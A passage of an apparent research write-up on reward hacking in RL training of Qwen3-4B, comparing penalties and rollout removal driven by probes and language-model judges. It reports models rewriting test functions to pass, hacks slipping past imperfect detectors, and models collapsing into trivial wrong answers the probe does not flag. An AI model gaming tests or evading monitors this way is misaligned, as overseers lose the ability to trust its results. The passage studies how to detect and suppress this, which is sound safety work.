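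Detectors also flag honest work. If the software subtracts a penalty P from every flagged rollout, and the detector wrongly flags a fraction f of the others, the average reward falls by about P · f. Leaving normalization aside, the exploit then becomes rarer only if

P > (1 − V)/(R − f)

A penalty of P = 1 takes away exactly what passing earns, so it corresponds to c = 0.

### Penalties and removal on Qwen3-4B

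*Steering RL Training* tested both the penalty and removal against the rewritten test function, with three runs of 200 steps for each setup. The penalty was 3 points, the same as the reward for passing. With a perfect detector, the trained models hacked in about 0% of answers under the penalty and 0.9% under removal. Both groups did better on the real task than a model trained without the loophole.

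The later study, with ten runs of 400 steps, showed that the small rise under removal was a real problem. Exploits broke out in four of the ten runs, even though the perfect detector removed every successful hack. The detector left in failed attempts to rewrite the tests, as well as correct programs that also rewrote them. Training kept reinforcing those correct programs and, with them, the rewriting. A developer who uses removal should flag every attempt, not just those that succeed.

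Imperfect detectors did worse. Across all detectors in *Steering RL Training*, hacking ended above 20% in four removal runs and one penalty run, and most runs ended with either no hacking or 40% to 60%. Recall seemed to matter more than accuracy. A language-model judge was right only about half the time during training but caught 85% to 95% of hacks. Using it for penalties still gave some protection, but when it was used for removal, the model hacked in two of three runs. Penalties lowered honest performance more than removal did, by about 2.3 percentage points at the same detector accuracy, because they also punish whatever else the wrongly flagged programs contain.

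The penalty run that failed used a simulated detector with 90% accuracy. Flagged hacks kept only the 0.5 points for format, while unflagged ones earned the full 3.5. The average hack earned 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 3.5 = 0.8, more than the 0.5 that most failures earned. The researchers calculate that a penalty of 4 would have lowered the average to −0.1. Our formula gives a similar threshold: with R = 0.9, f = 0.1 and no honest successes, P must exceed 1.25 times the reward for passing, or 3.75 points. The later study estimates that an honest attempt earns about 1.25 points once the model solves 35% of problems. At the starting rate of 20%, the same arithmetic gives 0.8, equal to the average hack.

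The formula also fits the later study's detectors, a judge and a probe (a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations). We calculated the last column for a pass rate of 20%, in multiples of the reward for passing.

| Detector | Recall | Honest rollouts flagged | Penalty needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe, strict threshold | 13% | 0.8% | 6.6 |
| Probe, standard threshold | 51% | 9.6% | 1.9 |
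| Probe, lenient threshold | 88% | 39.7% | 1.7 |
| Language-model judge | 67% | 3.5% | 1.3 |

At a penalty of 1, the model still hacked in most runs with the standard probe or the judge. Small penalties and strict thresholds did nothing to stop hacking, while larger penalties and higher recall suppressed it more. But when the researchers used a penalty of 2 and made it proportional to the probe's score, in 40% of runs the model collapsed into giving trivial wrong answers that the probe didn't flag.

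One result doesn't fit the formula, which requires a penalty of 2 for a simulated detector with 70% accuracy. None of the three runs with a penalty of 1 ended above 20% hacking. Growth may have been too slow for a 200-step run, because random penalties on 30% of rollouts widen the spread of rewards in a group and, by our estimate, cut the exploit's normalized advantage to about a third.

Removing rollouts also shrinks the batch. In one run with a probe, the software was removing more than half of all rollouts by the time hacking broke out. The few exploits that got through then made up a large part of each update and became the dominant behavior within a few steps.

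Recall measured before training is also likely to overestimate recall during training. In a third environment, where the model wrote short biographies and earned reward for inventing facts, the probe had a recall of 68% on its test data but only about 30% on the hacks that emerged during training. A developer who relies on a detector therefore has to keep measuring its recall on current rollouts, which requires some other way of labeling a sample of them.
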